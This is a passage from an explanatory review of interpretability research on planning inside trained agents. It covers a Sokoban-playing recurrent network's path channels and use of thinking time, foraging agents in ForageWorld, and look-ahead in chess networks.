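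These were simple levels with an obvious alternative. On hard levels, the other study's edits changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended move would have pushed the box somewhere it could never leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5%. The network may have been rejecting bad moves, which would be a sign that it evaluates plans. But the researchers edited only one square at a time, and they point out that the activations on other squares still contradicted the edit.

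Other evidence of evaluation comes from watching plans form. Bush and colleagues illustrate this with cases in which the network first plans an obvious route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one that works, and others in which it changes which box should go to which target. They also made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. On average across the episodes, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks.

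They also compared checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps and found that those with more accurate probes gained more from thinking time. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve together early in training.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, although it receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examines 13,702 of these loops and concludes that most of them give the network time to plan.

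The loops began when the plan was poor. The box probe, which predicts the agent's later pushes, scored 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at matching times in other episodes. Its score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. Six forced thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced each loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

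A rough calculation shows how much a loop must help to be worthwhile. Suppose a level takes 30 moves, and the boxes reach their targets on moves 8, 15, 22 and 30. At this study's γ of 0.97, the starting value is about 4.54. If a bad push leaves the last box stuck and the agent wanders until the 120-step limit, the return is about −1.26. For an agent that solves the level half the time, the value is therefore 1.64. A two-step loop delays all later rewards and adds two penalties, so it increases the expected return only if it raises the chance of success from 50% to at least 55%.

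Training should therefore favour loops only where extra time helps a lot, which fits the finding that they start when the plan is poor. The agent doesn't need to know that looping gives it extra time, because ordinary actor-critic updates could make loops more likely after an unsettled plan if they led to better returns. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop did only slightly better than one that always answered yes.

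### How the network builds a route

The probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process to individual weights. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, they identified 59 that represent future movements and called them path channels. For example, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

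They tested the labels by erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

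In a simplified example of how the network forms a route, a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 6, so the agent has to push the box right on each square from 1 to 5. The network first activates "push right" on squares 1 and 5. One set of weights then extends the route forward from the box to square 2, while another extends it backward from the target to square 4. At the next update, both reach square 3 and the route is complete. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to extend a route straight ahead until something blocks it.

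If there is a wall on square 3, the network gives that square a negative activation. The same weights that extend routes then carry the negative activation back along the row and cancel "push right" on the box's square. If "push down" was also active there, it can now replace "push right". When two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active.

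Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. In one level, the growing route ran into a wall, negative activation spread back along it, and the network found another way round. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing directions left both routes active.

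This process looks a lot like the spread of value in TD learning, where a signal also starts at the goal and moves back one step at a time to the states that lead there. In the corridor with the key, each step back took another episode of training, whereas in the DRC the signal moves back within a few ticks, with the weights frozen, on a board the network may never have seen. Training has stored a set of rules for extending routes, and the network uses them to work out a particular route when it needs one.

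Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to action values because the activations help choose between moves. They note, however, that the activations don't seem to fall with distance as discounted values would, and don't include the penalty of 0.1 per step. The network still tends to choose shorter routes, because a short route usually connects the box to the target before a long one does.

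### What the Sokoban critic adds

The DRC has a critic, but its value estimates play almost no part in this evidence. Guez and colleagues use the critic only to train the policy, and Bush and colleagues base their case on probes for movements.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* makes the most direct attempt to connect plans with value. A linear probe on the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network chose between routes by comparing their values, the squares along each route might carry that route's value. The researchers looked for this pattern in the single-square probes but did not find it.

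The whole-board probe was probably counting the squares the agent would step on. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic does much the same by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network forms the plan first and the critic then measures its length. A high value would mean that the network had found a short route, but a researcher would already need to know about the route to interpret the value that way.

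A further edit could test this. In the 30-move level above, the correct starting value is 4.54. Suppose a researcher edits the path channels so that the agent takes a detour of six extra steps before its first push, which lowers the correct value to 3.22. If the critic's estimate depends on the plan, it should fall towards 3.22 as soon as the plan changes, before the agent has moved, whereas an estimate based mostly on the level's layout should stay near 4.54.

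The published results on thinking time cover solve rates and plan accuracy, but don't show whether the critic's estimate also improves. Comparing the estimate before and after thinking would not be enough to show this, because thinking also changes the correct value. If thinking raises the chance of solving the example level from 50% to 60%, the correct value rises from 1.64 to 2.22. A critic could learn to add about 0.6 after a pause without gaining any information about the level.

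A better measure is whether thinking helps the critic distinguish levels the agent will solve from those it won't. The researcher would save the network's memory after zero, two, four and six thinking steps, run rollouts from each, and compare their returns with the critic's estimates. Repeating this with the path channels erased would show whether any improvement came from the plan. If the improvement disappeared, that would be good evidence that the critic's value was not simply cached.

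### Foraging in a large world

In Sokoban the agent sees the whole board, and the DRC's memory matches it square by square. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a setting with neither advantage. Their ForageWorld is a version of Craftax in which the agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only 9 by 11. Food patches run out for a while after the agent eats there, so it has to leave and come back later. The reward is 0.5 per step when health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.3 when one of them is below half.

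The agents had a general-purpose memory of 512 units and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization. In a new arena they first explored in widening loops, then returned to known patches by fairly direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed which patch an agent chose, using information from 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less or seen more cows, or that they had visited more recently, and they avoided patches where they had met more predators.

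These choices show that the agents remember and weigh several facts about places they can't see. But the agents could be using a learned rule to score each patch from those facts and heading for the highest-scoring one, without predicting what would happen on the way or after arrival.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "implicit planning" for planning by an agent without an explicit world model, and they measure how far ahead an agent plans by how far ahead they can decode its position. Linear decoders could predict position from the agent's memory better than chance for 50 to 100 steps ahead. This is much weaker evidence of planning than a decoded plan in Sokoban, because a memory of the agent's present position already gives some information about its future one. For example, an agent near the eastern edge of the arena will probably be further west 100 steps later, whatever it intends. A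 stronger test would compare moments when agents were in the same place, facing the same way, but went on to different patches.

Many of the agents were also trained to predict their current position relative to the start. Without this second objective, position decoding fell to chance and performance dropped in large arenas, so the position code did not come from reward alone.

The study did not test value estimates, although the critic uses the same memory as the policy. If the critic's estimate for a hungry agent fell when a remembered patch turned out to be empty, and fell less when the agent knew of another patch nearby, that would at least show that the estimate depends on remembered places. The study also did not edit the activations that predict future positions. Its results are good evidence for memory-guided choice, but they do not establish that the agents form and evaluate courses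 of action.

### Chess values with and without look-ahead

In chess, a network's value estimates can be good enough to play at grandmaster level without search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. The network learned to predict the chance of winning that the chess program Stockfish estimated for each legal move, and it played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games on the website Lichess.

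Unlike the Sokoban critic, these value estimates determine which moves are played, but they don't show how the network arrived at them. Stockfish searches many moves ahead, so training may have stored the results of that search as patterns the network can recognise. Or the network's layers may work through some continuations themselves. Either process could produce an accurate value in a single pass through the network.

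The network also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all have about a 99% chance of winning, their values do not favour the quickest win, so the network may choose moves that bring the win no closer. A planner that maximised only the chance of winning could have the same problem, so this behaviour results from not discounting for delay and is not evidence against look-ahead.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, with the program's search switched off. They chose difficult puzzles with one clearly best line of play and replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land often did unusual damage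 to the network's choice of first move. A simple probe could also predict that second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found the best line.

At least some of Leela's choices depend on moves that are still to come. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, extended the analysis and found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, including alternative lines, though the effect depended heavily on the position. Bush and colleagues point out that Jenner and colleagues did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. Unlike the DRC, Leela learns from games played with tree search. The evidence comes from its choice of moves, so it doesn't show how the network estimates the chance of winning.

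Two networks could both give White a 90% chance of winning in the same position, one because White is a rook ahead and the other because it has found a forced win. Their estimates would differ if the position were changed so that White no longer had the forced win but was still a rook ahead.

### Heuristics or search?

The Sokoban researchers disagree about how much the DRC's planning resembles search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers tried and failed to find values for individual plans. They also found that the number of thinking steps a level required had little relation to the number of positions explored by A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first.

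Some of the network's mistakes also look more like those of a heuristic. In one level, it never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target. In another, it succeeds with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. It can solve long zigzag corridors in grids up to 15 by 15 squares but fails in larger ones, however many thinking steps it gets. The researchers also found plans in a network without memory, which had to recompute them at every step. A probe can therefore find a plan even in a network that cannot use extra thinking time to improve it.

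The later work on path channels answers part of this by finding two candidate routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them, both missing from the earlier evidence. It also explains the zigzag failures fairly well. Making the route-extending weights 1.2 times as strong let the same network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, so it seems to have had a suitable procedure whose signal faded over long distances.

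The missing values are also less of a problem than they appear, because an algorithm can search without them. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, finds the shortest route without giving any route a value. It extends all routes one step at a time and takes the first to reach the goal. The DRC similarly prefers whichever route connects first, though this works less reliably.

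Whether the DRC evaluates its plans is then partly a matter of definition. It does not seem to predict the return from each route and compare the results, but it does cancel a route that would run into a wall, and that depends on where the route leads. This counts as planning under the definition that Bush and colleagues use, in which an agent forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. A stricter definition that requires comparing predicted returns would exclude it.

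Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Their evidence supports this in a limited sense, because the network's goal is to connect boxes to targets and its rules for doing so apply only to movement on a grid. They found the main components in four other training runs, so the result is not specific to one network. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in the game Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

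Adaptation to changes the network never encountered in training is the hardest behavior to explain by heuristics alone. Bush and colleagues show the DRC revising its plans in levels where walls appear or disappear partway through. This is close to a revaluation test in which the agent can see that the transitions have changed. They give examples but no success rate, and they read the revised plans from the probes without using the critic.
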